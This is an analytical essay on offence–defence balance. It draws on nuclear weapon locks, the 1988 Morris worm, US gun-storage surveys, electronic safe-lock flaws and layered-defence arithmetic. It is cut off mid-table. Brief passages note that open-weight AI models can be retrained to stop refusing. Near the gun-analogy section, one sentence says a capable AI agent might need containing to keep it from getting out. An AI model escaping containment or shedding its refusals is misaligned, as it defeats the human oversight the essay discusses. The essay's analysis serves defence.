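# Offence and defence in dangerous technologies: why safeguards often lag and when they keep pace

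## What counts as attack, defence and a safeguard

Military scholars, computer security researchers and infectious disease specialists all study offence and defence. They ask how easily a technology lets someone do harm, how easily others can prevent or survive that harm, and which ability comes first. The usual examples are guns, software, pathogens (viruses, bacteria and other organisms that cause disease) and, in recent years, AI models.

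The United States was late to put locks on its nuclear weapons in Europe. It began stationing them there in 1954, and some sat on allied aircraft, ready for take-off, with allied pilots. At one base, by a well-known account, the only visible sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. President John F. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, were so worried that they stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government documents. Kennedy's order of 6 June 1962, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), committed the government to "permissive links" for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. These are locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code.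 A week earlier Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had reported that usable hardware already existed and that a crash programme could equip all the weapons in Europe "at relatively small cost". Wiesner expected even the largest version of the programme to finish in August 1964, but in 1974 many of the smaller battlefield weapons still had no such lock.

The general claim is that new technologies often let people do harm before anyone can prevent it.

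### The balance as a ratio of costs

The offence–defence balance is the cost of an attack relative to the cost of preventing or withstanding it, for a given attacker, defender and aim. If an attack costs 3 units and stopping it costs 1, the balance favours defence, because the attacker has to spend three times as much as the defender to win. If those costs are reversed, the balance favours offence.

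The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones used the same figures in 1995 to describe a state that must invest $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has invested $1 million. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann likewise compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

A defender benefits from a favourable cost ratio only after paying for the defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of organisations that are slow to update their security, treats it as trivial that an attacker who spends something beats a defender who spends nothing. If a lock costs 1 and defeating it costs 3, the attacker doesn't have to spend the 3 when the owner hasn't bought the lock.

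The simple ratio also rests on two assumptions, which Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, set out to remove. One is that the ratio stays fixed, so that if $3 million just beats $1 million, $6 million must just beat $2 million. The other is that an attack either succeeds or fails, with no chance and no degrees in it. Their version starts from a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after spending A against a defender who has spent D. Choose a level of success, S\*, and find the smallest A that achieves it. The balance is then

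R(D) = D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S\*)

In the example above, R is 1 ÷ 3. Garfinkel and Dafoe put the defender's spending on top so that a higher number means an easier attack. Because R depends on D, it can change as the defender spends more and the attacker has to spend more in response. This change is the scaling of the balance.

For attacks that can partly succeed, such as sabotage of a power grid, they offer a second measure, which is how well the attacker does at a fixed ratio of the two budgets. If equal budgets give the attacker a 20 per cent chance of success today, and a 40 per cent chance after both budgets double, the balance has moved towards offence.

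All of this is hard to measure. Costs can include money, forces or anything else the two sides give up. Money is the easiest to count, but published estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs still differ by a factor of a million, according to Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. Lohn also found that people use "offence-defence balance" to mean different things, including total spending on each side, the damage attacks do, the power to coerce and the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. Total spending is an especially poor guide. A bank may spend more on security than all its attackers together because it has more to lose, even though each attack costs more to mount than to stop. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, include damage in their definition, so the balance shifts towards defenders when attacks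 become "costlier or less consequential". That fits the word "withstand" in the cost ratio, because a hospital that can restore its records within an hour has a defence even if an intruder gets in.

Lohn doubts that a single balance for a whole field is possible or even desirable, and the nuclear locks support this because their effectiveness depended on the attacker. In the papers behind the White House order, Wiesner distinguished four jobs a lock might do: stop a lone deranged individual, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorised use by troops in a crisis, or make a weapon useless to a foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably be decisive against the individual. They were not enough against a foreign power, because engineers had yet to develop a weapon that would destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

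The vocabulary of offence and defence comes from the study of war between states. Lohn credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with starting the theory in 1978, and later writers applied it to software, biology and AI. A military rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's force, but the common belief in computer security is that the attacker has the advantage. Lohn found no consensus on that belief.

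### Safeguards, hardening and countermeasures

Protection can act on the dangerous thing, on the target, or on one particular attack.

A safeguard limits who can use a dangerous thing or what they can do with it. Trigger locks and firearms licences are safeguards for guns. In a computer attack, the dangerous thing is the attacker's tool, so safeguards include selling intrusion software only to vetted customers and training an AI model to refuse requests for attack code. For pathogens, they include restricted access to laboratories and checks by companies that make DNA to order. All of these stop working when the attacker can get an unguarded copy elsewhere, so they become less effective with diffusion, the spread of a capability from the few who first have it to many others as it gets cheaper. An open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is an extreme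 case, because users can retrain their own copy until it no longer refuses.

Hardening makes the target able to withstand attack. Body armour protects against bullets, carefully written software against intruders, and good ventilation and air filters against airborne disease. A filter works even if nobody knows which virus is in the room. Hardening can therefore work against attacks that nobody has seen yet, but someone has to pay for it at every target worth protecting.

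A countermeasure is a response to a particular, known attack. A maker of body armour adds a stronger plate after a new bullet goes through the old one. A software company issues a patch, a change to a program that removes a flaw. A drug company develops a vaccine against one virus. Countermeasures can be very effective, but work on one cannot start until someone has identified what it must counter.

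The same object can be a safeguard or a defence depending on where it is used. A lock on a gun cabinet is a safeguard because it keeps the weapon from a thief, while a lock on the front door is a defence because it makes the house harder to break into. Bengio and colleagues define a safeguard differently, as any protective measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. That definition is narrower than the one used here because it covers only AI, but broader because it includes any kind of protective measure.

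Safeguards are hardest to design for dual-use technologies, which serve both harmful and protective or peaceful purposes. A program that searches code for flaws helps both the company that wants to fix them and attackers who want to exploit them, so a rule that keeps it from attackers may also keep it from the company. A dual-use technology can still help one side more than the other. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of AI models that predict how proteins behave. Defenders with a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

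### A flaw, an exploit and a patch

Three more terms come from software. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw. The patch gap is the time during which an exploit exists but a given system has not been fixed.

On the evening of 2 November 1988 someone released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (Spafford, 2003) gives estimates that the worm had infected 3,000 to 6,000 of the internet's roughly 60,000 computers at its height. One vulnerability was in a small program that looked up information about users. It read a line of text from the network without checking whether the line fitted into the memory set aside for it. The worm's exploit was to send a line too long to fit. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory and changed what the program did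 next, which let the worm in.

Programmers at Berkeley published interim steps against the Morris worm by 5 o'clock the next morning, less than 12 hours after it appeared. By about 9 that evening they had posted patches for all the flaws it used to break in. This was fast, but the patch gap on each machine ends only when somebody installs the fix there. Some sites had disconnected from the internet to quarantine themselves, so they did not receive the instructions for stopping the worm. Organised defence came later still, with the country's first computer emergency response team dating from a few days after the attack, according to *The Morris Worm*, the FBI's account of the case.

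The aftermath also shows how a countermeasure differs from hardening. The patches closed the particular holes, but programmers kept using standard routines that do not check the length of their input, which had caused the memory flaw. Spafford counted hundreds of vulnerabilities of the same type over the following 15 years. The worm had also guessed passwords by testing lists of common words against a file that any user could read, and some sites reported that this broke more than half their passwords. Modern versions of Unix, the operating system involved, keep that information in a restricted file and slow down repeated guesses, which helps against any password guessing, not just the worm's.

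Security researchers call a software flaw a zero-day vulnerability when its maker does not yet know about the flaw and so has had zero days to fix it. Attackers can exploit such a flaw before any patch exists.

### Three claims that people run together

"Offence has the advantage" can mean that attack is currently cheaper than defence, that attack is improving faster than defence, or that a new capability arrives before its safeguard. Each of these can be true while the other two are false.

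In an imaginary example, the attack is a device that opens cars by copying the radio signal from the owner's key. The owner's defence is a shielded case for the key and a better lock, which together can defeat the device. The safeguard is a law that limits sales of the device to locksmiths, though a thief may still find a dishonest locksmith. The costs below are for one car in the first and third years.

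| Town | Thief's cost | Owner's cost | Law takes effect | What is true there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, then 10 | 30, then 30 | With the first sale | Attack is cheaper now |
| B | 90, then 45 | 30, then 30 | With the first sale | Attack is improving faster |
| C | 90, then 90 | 30, then 30 | Two years after the first sale | The capability came before its safeguard |

In Town A theft is cheap, even though nothing is changing and the law came in on time. In Town B owners still have the advantage in the third year, but if the thief's cost halves again, it will fall to 22.5, below the owner's 30. In Town C thieves could buy the device without restriction for two years, yet an owner who spent 30 was safe throughout.

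Researchers combine these claims in different ways. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) gives strong evidence that some attacks now need few resources. Language models write plausible but false reports of software flaws in seconds, and experts spend hours or days checking them. The paper also cites research on attackers who hide new vulnerabilities inside supposed bug fixes, where attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending and automated defences caught only around 62 per cent. It takes a Town A position, but allows that defensive AI may restore the balance in the long run.

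*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) is closer to Town B. It models an arms race mathematically, with both sides investing in AI, and compares what each gains from one more unit of spending. The defender can start with the better return. But the attacker's investment both strengthens its attacks and degrades the AI defences already in place. The more of these the defender has installed, the more there is to degrade, so the defender's own investment can shrink its early lead. This result describes the effect of rising budgets, so it predicts a change over time only if budgets do rise, and we cannot tell from a model of this kind how large the effect is in practice.

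*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI is often "offense dominant" for two separate reasons. Defence against engineered pathogens comes late, because cures take a long time to develop and a self-replicating pathogen spreads in the meantime. Defenders of critical infrastructure are already at a disadvantage, because an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw and they have to deal with all of them. Neither reason shows that the attacker's advantage is growing. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) claims both that offensive uses of AI are often easier to develop and deploy, and that this imbalance will grow exponentially as the number of things open to attack does. Evidence that offensive uses are easier to develop and deploy doesn't show that the imbalance will grow.

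This difference affects what people should do. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends spreading dual-use technologies widely when they favour defence, and restricting those that favour offence and could cause a catastrophe. A restriction need last only until the safeguard arrives if lateness is the only problem, but it has no such end date if attack will stay cheaper whatever defenders build. Differential technology development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones relative to them, makes most sense where the order of arrival can still change. The order could have been different for the nuclear locks. The weapons were already in Europe, and Wiesner's review found nothing in the price or the engineering that required them to go without locks.

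## The gun and the gun safe

The nuclear weapons in Europe could have arrived with locks already on them. A comparison with household guns gives reasons to expect the opposite as a rule. As an argument it has four premises:

1. A gun is useful to its owner without a safe.
2. A gun safe has no purpose until there are guns, so it comes second.
3. A gun needs to work only when someone fires it, but a safe has to resist every method of opening it, all the time.
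4. The owner pays for the safe, while other people bear much of the harm if there isn't one.

The conclusion is that the ability to do harm comes before the safeguard. This is a claim about timing, so it could be true even where an attack costs far more than preventing it. Three of the four premises need correcting, though all four sound like common sense. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which has many guns and regular surveys of how people store them.

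### Owners without safes

Many American gun owners manage without a safe. In a national survey in June and July 2025, 31.2 per cent of adults with a gun at home said that at least one was usually both loaded and unlocked (Jarratt, Marvin and colleagues, 2026, *Alcohol Use, Firearm Storage, and Suicide Risk Among US Adults*). About half of these adults gave protection as the main reason for having a gun in the home, and 28 per cent gave hunting, recreation or sport.

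Another survey, from early 2025, covered only locked storage. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Over 1 in 3 Adults in Households With Guns*, 61 per cent of people in gun households said all the guns were in a locked place and 20 per cent said none were. Dolan (2026) reports in *Millions of American gun owners leave firearms in cars* that about 27 per cent of gun owners leave guns unattended in vehicles, often in the centre console or glove compartment.

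Many parents leave guns unlocked as well. In a survey of nearly 900 gun-owning parents in December 2024, about 35 per cent kept every gun locked and unloaded, and 21 per cent kept at least one unlocked and loaded. The researchers estimated that 6.7 million children lived with a loaded, unlocked gun (Northeastern Global News, *Nearly 7 million kids live in a home*, 2026). In 2015 the number was about 4.6 million, but *Firearm Storage in US Households With Children* (Miller and Azrael, 2022) gives the same share for that year, 21 per cent of homes with both children and guns.

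So parents seem to store guns about as carefully as before, but more homes with children have them. About a third of homes with children had a gun in 2015. The share reached 40 per cent by 2021 and was the same in 2024. The latest estimate is that 32 million children live with guns, up from the roughly 22 million implied by the 2015 figures.

For an owner who wants protection, a gun may even be more useful without a safe. The survey of June and July 2025 also made people choose between two statements. One favoured locking guns up to reduce the risk of a suicide in the home, even if this made them slower to reach in an emergency. The other favoured leaving them unlocked for quick access, even if this made a suicide more likely. Anestis and Bond (2026), in *Factors Associated With Prioritizing Quick Firearm Access Over Suicide Prevention*, found that 36.5 per cent chose quick access. A forced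 choice is a crude measure of opinion, but the answers were associated with how people stored their guns. Of those who chose quick access, 58 per cent had a loaded, unlocked gun at home, compared with 16 per cent of those who chose the lock.

The premise that a gun is useful without a safe is therefore true, and if anything too weak, because it implies that the owner can add a safe later at no loss. More than a third of the people who would have to use a safe think it takes away part of what they bought the gun for.

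### Strongboxes are older than guns

Strongboxes clad in iron and bronze stood in the entrance halls of rich houses in Pompeii when Vesuvius buried the city in AD 79. The earliest known guns come from China in the thirteenth century, and Europeans had them by the fourteenth. The first Europeans to own hand cannons could therefore have locked them in chests immediately.

People had safes for silver and documents before they had guns, so gun owners could use a safeguard that already existed. A safeguard can carry over like this when the new danger behaves like something people already guard. A gun is solid and stays where its owner puts it, so whatever keeps thieves away from silver also keeps them away from a gun. People can adapt older safeguards even to some quite unfamiliar dangers. The sites that disconnected from the internet during the Morris worm were using quarantine, which is centuries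 older than computers.

The rule that owners should use the safe came late. The first American state law making owners criminally liable when a child gets hold of an unsecured gun dates from 1989. By January 2025, 35 states and the District of Columbia had some version of such a law. The technology of steel and locks does not explain such a long delay. Likewise, Wiesner found usable hardware for nuclear locks before anyone had ordered its use.

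Some safeguards had to wait for guns, because guns raise a problem that silver doesn't. An owner may want to reach a gun within seconds, in the dark, while keeping it out of reach of everyone else in the house. Chethan Sathya, a surgeon who directs a centre for gun violence prevention in New York, points to small fingerprint safes, smart holsters and smart guns, which are designed to work only for an authorised user. Sathya told NPR that such devices could raise the rate of safe storage because they don't get in the owner's way (*About 7 million kids live in a home*, carried by Michigan Public, 2026). These devices came after guns, as the argument predicts, but they also came after computing and cheap sensors, so part of the delay has nothing to do with guns.

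### How long a safe holds

No safe can resist every method of attack forever, so Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing company, rates a safe by how long it resists skilled testers using a particular set of tools. The testers know how the safe is built, and only the time they spend working on it with a tool counts.

| UL rating | Working time | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Residential Security Container, level I | 5 minutes | Hand tools such as hammers, screwdrivers and pry bars |
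| TL-15 | 15 minutes | Hand tools and portable electric tools such as drills |
| TL-30 | 30 minutes | The same, with power saws and abrasive cutting wheels |
| TRTL-30 | 30 minutes | The same, with cutting torches |
| TXTL-60 | 60 minutes | The same, with explosives |

Many home gun safes carry only the five-minute residential rating. A safe needs to hold out for longer than an intruder is willing or able to work on it. Five minutes is enough if an alarm brings someone in four, but even thirty is too short if the family is away for a fortnight and nobody hears the drill. Burglars usually don't know whether anyone is coming, which also helps the owner.

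The demand that a safe resist every method of attack is closer to the truth, because a rating covers only the methods that testers try. *Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2016) describes how a researcher known as Plore worked out the codes of electronic locks, of the kind used on home safes, that UL had classed as "Type 1 High Security". Someone who has the code can open the safe without breaking through the steel.

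Nine years later the same thing happened on a larger scale. In 2023 it emerged that the American company Liberty Safe had given the authorities the code to a customer's safe. To find out how it could have done this, two security researchers, Mark Omo and James Rowley, began taking apart the electronic locks that the company bought from a supplier called Securam. They presented the results in August 2025 at DEF CON 33, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In *Cash, Drugs, and Guns* (Omo and Rowley, 2025), they reported that they could open the locks in seconds, including high-security models with UL certification.

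The flaws are in Securam ProLogic locks, which several safe brands use. The consultancy Timewell lists Liberty Safe, Fort Knox, High Noble, FireKing, ProSteel and Rhino Metals among them. Gun owners, shops and pharmacies use such locks, and Grunwald notes in *Safe locks from SecuRam* that they are also sold in Europe. The researchers found two ways to open them. Omo considered the more dangerous one a misuse of a function meant to let locksmiths help locked-out customers, and said it seemed to work on almost any ProLogic lock in the world.

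Omo and Rowley had told Securam about both flaws in the spring of 2024. A representative threatened to refer them to the company's lawyers for trade libel if they went public, and they stayed silent until the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave them free legal help. Even then they withheld the details needed to repeat the attack. In a second post, *Hacking Electronic Safes*, Schneier (2025) reports that Securam said in 2025 it would update its locks by the end of the year but had no plans to patch those already sold. Owners who want the flaws gone have to replace the lock, and if they keep it, the patch gap could last as long as the safe.

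Omo and Rowley blame the standards as well as the company, because they think the rules for testing electronic security devices are long out of date. That seems fair, since a safe can resist a drill for its full rated time and still open in seconds through a route nobody had tested. The defender has to think of that route before an attacker goes looking for it.

The other half of the premise, that a gun needs to work only when someone fires it, applies to an attacker's gun. An attacker chooses the moment and can load the gun an hour before. A householder who keeps a gun against burglars doesn't know whether one will ever come, so the gun has to be ready every night, much as the safe has to work every night. Many owners give this as their reason for leaving the safe open or not having one.

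### The owner's costs and other people's harm

A large gun safe is expensive, but a simple cable lock is cheap, and many American police departments hand them out free. For many owners, the delay in reaching a locked gun is a bigger drawback than the price of the safe or lock.

Who bears the harm depends on how the gun is misused. Theft is the clearest case of harm to someone other than the owner. If a thief takes a pistol from a glove compartment, the owner loses the pistol, but anyone the thief later threatens with it may lose much more. School shootings are another case. James Alan Fox, a criminologist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that nearly half of the school shooters in surveys had taken their gun from a relative, usually without permission.

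Suicides make up most gun deaths in the United States, and the idea that owners neglect safe storage because the harm falls on other people does not explain them well. The great majority of people who die by gun suicide are gun owners, so the person who decided how to store the gun is usually also the victim. When the victim is a child, the loss falls on the owner's family, and one would expect parents to take it seriously.

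Respondents with children at home were less likely to prefer quick access to their guns. The figures from Anestis and Bond work out at about 24 per cent of them, compared with about 42 per cent of those without children at home. But parents tend to lock guns up better when their children are young than when they are teenagers, although teenagers are at much greater risk. Guns kill 7.5 in every 100,000 Americans aged 12 to 17 each year, compared with 0.6 in every 100,000 younger children. Many owners also don't believe that keeping a gun at home is risky. Jarratt and colleagues report that, in the same 2025 survey, 55 per cent thought that a gun in the home had no effect on the risk of suicide, and 85 per cent thought that it helped to keep people safe during a home invasion.

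The premise about payment therefore explains why owners leave guns unlocked in cars better than it explains why they leave them unlocked in bedrooms. Owners who leave guns unlocked at home would bear much of the harm themselves. They either misjudge the risk or accept it so that they can reach the gun quickly, and making them pay for damage to strangers wouldn't change either.

### What locks do, and what laws about locks do

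A lock can stop only people who can't open it. *Firearm Storage and Firearm Suicide* (Miller, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether locks prevent gun suicides, using records of 725 people who died by suicide in 1993 and had lived in homes with guns. It compared those who used a gun with those who died another way. If locks do prevent gun suicides, locked guns should be less common in the homes of the people who used a gun.

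Among people aged 15 to 20 who died by suicide, those from homes where every gun was locked were less likely to have used a gun. All 7 who died by other means came from such homes, while 26 of the 43 who used a gun came from homes with an unlocked one. Adults showed no such difference, presumably because they have the key. Their odds ratio for having all guns locked was 1.15, where 1 means no association, with a margin of error from 0.67 to 1.95. The result for the younger group rests on only 50 people and the data are more than thirty years old, but this was the only public source that recorded both gun storage and the method of suicide. In a discussion of children who use a parent's gun, Matthew Miller, the lead author, said that locking guns up reduces the risk of gun suicide threefold, Michigan Public reports.

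Locks also fail against teenagers more often than parents think. *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide* (MacAllister, Miller and Swanson, 2025) cites a study in which nearly a quarter of American adolescents in homes where every gun was locked could get to a loaded one in less than five minutes. Most of their parents said that the child could never do so without an adult's help. UL's rating for residential safes is also five minutes, but its test doesn't account for someone who knows where the family keeps the spare key.

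Child-access prevention laws are meant to get more owners to lock up their guns. They hold owners responsible for harm, or possible harm, when a minor gets an unsecured gun. The strictest versions punish careless storage even if no child ever touches the gun.

The broadest review of these laws comes from RAND, an American research organisation that spent ten years grading the evidence on gun policy. The final planned edition (RAND, 2026), published in January, covers 207 studies and 18 types of policy. It gives its highest grade, "supportive", to the evidence that child-access laws reduce gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among young people, according to a summary by the news site We Are The Mighty. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reports that the reviewers had already reached the same level of confidence in 2020 about deliberate and accidental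 deaths and injuries among children.

A high grade means the reviewers are fairly sure that the laws help, not that they help a lot. In the studies behind RAND's 2024 edition, the estimated reduction in gun suicides among young people ranges from 10 to 76 per cent.

The true effect may be below even the bottom of that range. MacAllister and colleagues looked again at one of the studies, in which Kivisto and colleagues had found that the laws went with a 13 per cent lower rate of adolescent gun suicide. The same study had found a 9 per cent lower rate of adolescent suicide by other methods, which a lock on a gun ought not to affect. This suggests that something else about those states was lowering both rates. If it lowered both in the same proportion, dividing one rate ratio by the other removes it:

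0.87 ÷ 0.913 ≈ 0.95

This leaves a reduction of about 5 per cent. They repeated the calculation with adult gun suicide as the comparison, because most adults who die this way could have opened the lock. This gives 0.87 ÷ 0.944 ≈ 0.92, a reduction of about 8 per cent. The margins of error for both results include no effect.

The correction could also go too far. Suicides are sometimes imitated, so fewer gun suicides might in time mean fewer by other methods, and the division would then remove a real benefit of the law. A lock meant for a child might also stop an adult in the house who doesn't own the gun. MacAllister and colleagues think both effects are small, and point out that only about 3 per cent of adults in homes with children and guns don't own one of the guns. *Association between youth-focused firearm laws and youth suicides* gives an older estimate of similar size, 8.3 per cent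 fewer suicides of all kinds among people aged 14 to 17 between 1976 and 2001.

The estimates for accidents are larger but no more consistent. *State gun safe storage laws and child mortality due to firearms* (1997) found 23 per cent fewer accidental gun deaths among children under 15 while the laws were in force. *The effect of child access prevention laws on unintentional child firearm fatalities* (2006), with data up to 2000, found that deaths fell more in most states with these laws than in states without them. After adjustment for how common guns were and for state and national effects, the falls were statistically significant only in Florida and California. Most gun injuries are not fatal, and *The Effect of Child Access Prevention Laws on Non-Fatal Gun Injuries* found substantial reductions in these injuries, using hospital records from 1988 to 2001. The campaign group Everytown reports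 35 per cent fewer accidental shootings by children in states that require owners to lock up their guns, but that figure doesn't adjust for the many other differences between states.

*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, a RAND study of six classes of gun law, estimated that child-access laws reduced gun deaths of all kinds and at all ages by about 6 per cent. The estimated effect was small and uncertain, but child-access laws were still the most likely of the six classes to save lives.

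Part of the problem is that many of these laws barely change how owners store their guns. About half of owners don't know whether their state has one, and in the survey that MacAllister and colleagues cite, owners in states with a law were no more likely to lock up their guns than owners in other states. In *Locked and Unloaded*, Kruis, Choi and Kinney (2026) likewise found that state storage laws had little influence on what owners did, while owners with safety training stored guns more securely. But *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US* reports that owners in the states with the strictest laws were less likely to leave guns unsecured, even after adjustment for other differences.

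Talking to owners may work better than threatening them with a penalty they haven't heard of. Sathya's health system in New York has had more than 200,000 conversations with patients about guns at home, and Sathya, who runs the programme, says a substantial number of families locked up their guns as a result. Miller and colleagues, however, conclude that past efforts to persuade households with children have not succeeded.

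A lock on a gun probably protects a teenager much more than a law requiring locks does. For guns, a good part of the lag is between having a safeguard and using it, and a comparison of invention dates leaves out this delay.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Stopping a bullet takes body armour, which is a form of hardening. Even a much better gun safe wouldn't protect someone facing a loaded gun. The comparison can therefore help explain why a safeguard comes late, but it can't show that attack is cheaper than defence or improving faster, so it doesn't support the argument that offence has the advantage in general.

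A gun safe restrains children, visitors and thieves, but not the owner. It doesn't stop an owner who means to shoot someone and, judging by the adult suicide figures, does little to protect an owner in despair. Many safeguards on newer technologies are meant to restrain the user as well, as when an AI model refuses to write attack code for a paying customer. This can work while a company runs the model on its own computers, because the customer can't remove the refusal. Users of an open-weight model can remove it, just as a gun owner can open the safe, so it restrains only those who don't want to. For this reason, Open Forum's *Balance of terror* rejects the idea that open-weight models are safer because millions of people can improve them.

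A gun is a dual-use technology, and a lock that delays a burglar for five minutes may also delay the owner for ten seconds in an emergency. This conflict reached the Supreme Court in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008). The District required people to keep guns at home unloaded and either taken apart or fitted with a trigger lock, and the Court struck the rule down because it made self-defence impossible. The Court added that its reasoning didn't cast doubt on storage laws meant to prevent accidents, and dozens of states still have them. A research director at the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, therefore overstated the ruling when he cited it to argue that mandatory storage laws run into the "brick wall" of the Constitution. He was responding, in a piece that TheGunMag reported, to a survey in which 74 per cent of Americans supported laws requiring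 owners to lock up guns not in use.

Guns are also hard to copy. A thief who steals one gun has only that gun, and the owner can see that it is gone. Locking up nine guns in ten keeps those nine from the thief. But someone who copies a program or the parameters of an AI model leaves the original in place and can make any number of further copies for almost nothing, so guarding 99 copies out of 100 achieves very little. 3D-printed guns fall in between, because the design files are easy to copy but each gun still needs a printer, material and some skill.

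Finally, a gun can't act by itself, so a gun safe only has to keep people out. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one, can run commands and look for flaws in software. A safeguard around a capable agent may also have to keep the agent from getting out, a problem that neither the design of gun safes nor UL's tests address.

### Three questions that remain

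Without the gun analogy, the argument depends on three questions. The first is how many ways in the defender has to find and close, when the attacker needs only one. The second is how long it takes to put protection in place where people need it, and whether it then lasts long enough. The third is who pays for the protection or accepts the delay it causes, and who gets hurt when nobody does.

The answers to the three questions can differ within a single case. When a gun is kept in a bedroom with a teenager next door, nobody has to search for anything, and the lock has been on sale for generations. The only remaining question is whether the owner will accept the inconvenience, which is mostly seconds of delay. For a family with a Securam lock, all three answers were bad. One overlooked route was enough to open the safe, more than a year passed between the warning to the maker and the public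 talk, and the maker gave existing customers no patch.

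## Finding one gap and closing them all

A single function meant for locksmiths could open almost any Securam ProLogic lock, however thick the steel around it. Anyone defending a computer network or a border has the same problem, because they have to close every gap while an attacker needs to find only one left open. How much this helps the attacker depends on how many gaps there are, what an attacker can reach through them and how hard each side searches for them.

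### The arithmetic of one gap

Suppose a system has n gaps and the defender closes each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are closed is p^n, so the chance that at least one stays open is

1 − p^n

If a defender has a 99 per cent chance of closing each gap, independently of the others, the chance that at least one stays open is 63 per cent for 100 gaps and 99 per cent for 500. To reduce that chance to 10 per cent with 500 gaps, the defender could miss only about one gap in 4,700 on average.

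The formula can exaggerate the danger, because gaps often share a cause. Suppose one mistaken setting opens all 500 gaps, and the defender makes that mistake one time in a hundred. Each gap still has a 99 per cent chance of being closed, but the chance that at least one is open falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent. An open gap also does no harm until an attacker finds it, and it may not lead to anything valuable.

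The same arithmetic can favour the defender when an attack takes several steps, because the defender needs to detect only one of them, provided that someone acts on the alarm. An intruder may have to get past a firewall, install a program without setting off the antivirus software, steal a password and copy files without anyone noticing the traffic. If an attack takes ten such steps and the defender has a 20 per cent chance of detecting each one, the attacker goes undetected only 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, of the time. With twenty steps, the figure is about 1 per cent.

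Lohn lists "attackers only need one success" as an argument that cyber conflict favours offence, and "attackers must penetrate all defenses" as an argument that it favours defence. Both can be true of the same system, because an attacker needs only one successful campaign, but that campaign has to get past every layer of defence. Sometimes there are hardly any layers, as with Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that came to light in 2014 and let outsiders read private data straight from web servers.

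### Many layers and many attackers

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, combines the two calculations. Let f be the chance that a single layer of defence fails, n the number of layers and N the number of attempts. The chance of at least one break-in is

L = 1 − (1 − f^n)^N

f^n is the chance that one attempt gets past every layer. The rest of the expression is the one-gap formula, with attempts in place of gaps.

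Lohn asks what happens if AI makes attacks both numerous and varied. Every copy of a worm uses the same attack, so a target that stops one copy usually stops them all. AI agents might each try something different, which would give every attempt a new chance of succeeding.

In Lohn's example, if ten layers each fail 43 per cent of the time, five attackers together have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in. With 25 such layers, it would take about 1.5 million attempts to reach the same chance. Each extra layer more than doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs for the same chance of success, so a defender can offset a huge increase in attacks by adding relatively few layers.

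The layers don't have to stop the attacker if they delay the attack long enough for the defender to detect it. Lohn writes λ for the rate at which the defender detects an intruder and τ for the time an intruder needs to get past one layer. Their product, λτ, is the speed of detection relative to the speed of attack. The chance that an intruder gets past all n layers undetected is e^(−λτn).

With ten layers and λτ = 1, that chance is about 1 in 22,000. If attackers become twice as fast and defenders don't, λτ falls to 0.5 and the chance rises to about 1 in 150. The defender would need twenty layers to bring it back to 1 in 22,000. If both sides double their speed, the chance for each attempt stays the same, although faster attackers can make more attempts in a month.

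It is hard to say which way AI will move this ratio. Computers already scan networks automatically, and stolen files can't travel faster than the connection allows. Many intruders also move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can slow them further, for instance by locking an account after several wrong passwords or requiring a person to approve large transfers.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so they don't have to break the same layer twice. Suppose there are 15 layers, each takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each attempt. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them breaks in undetected is less than 5 per cent. Doubling the number of attackers raises that chance to about 9 per cent, while doubling the number of layers instead cuts it to about 1 in 50 million.

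These results are encouraging, but they depend heavily on the layers being independent. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 turns up an administrator's password that works at every layer. Then 100,000 independent attempts will almost certainly turn up at least one, and adding layers won't help. A shared cause that makes gaps open and close together protects the defender, but one that makes layers fail together is dangerous. Each layer can also slow down or annoy the people who use the system.

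### When both sides search harder

Lohn treats the quality of each layer as given. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when attacker and defender both put in more effort. Their function F(A, D) gives the attacker's expected success, and economists call this kind of function a contest success function. They work one out for land invasions and another for software flaws.

In the invasion model, a border has N points where the attacker might strike. The defender can't tell which, so it spreads its force D evenly. The attacker concentrates on as many points as it can fill, but only a force of size M can usefully fight at any one of them. If B is the advantage in numbers needed to break through, and Aᵢ is the attacking force at point i, the force that gets through is

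F(A, D) = the sum, over all N points, of max(0, Aᵢ − B × min(M, D ÷ N))

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with ten points, a required advantage of two to one and a maximum force of 1 at each point. When the two armies are the same size, those numbers give:

| Size of each army | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|---|
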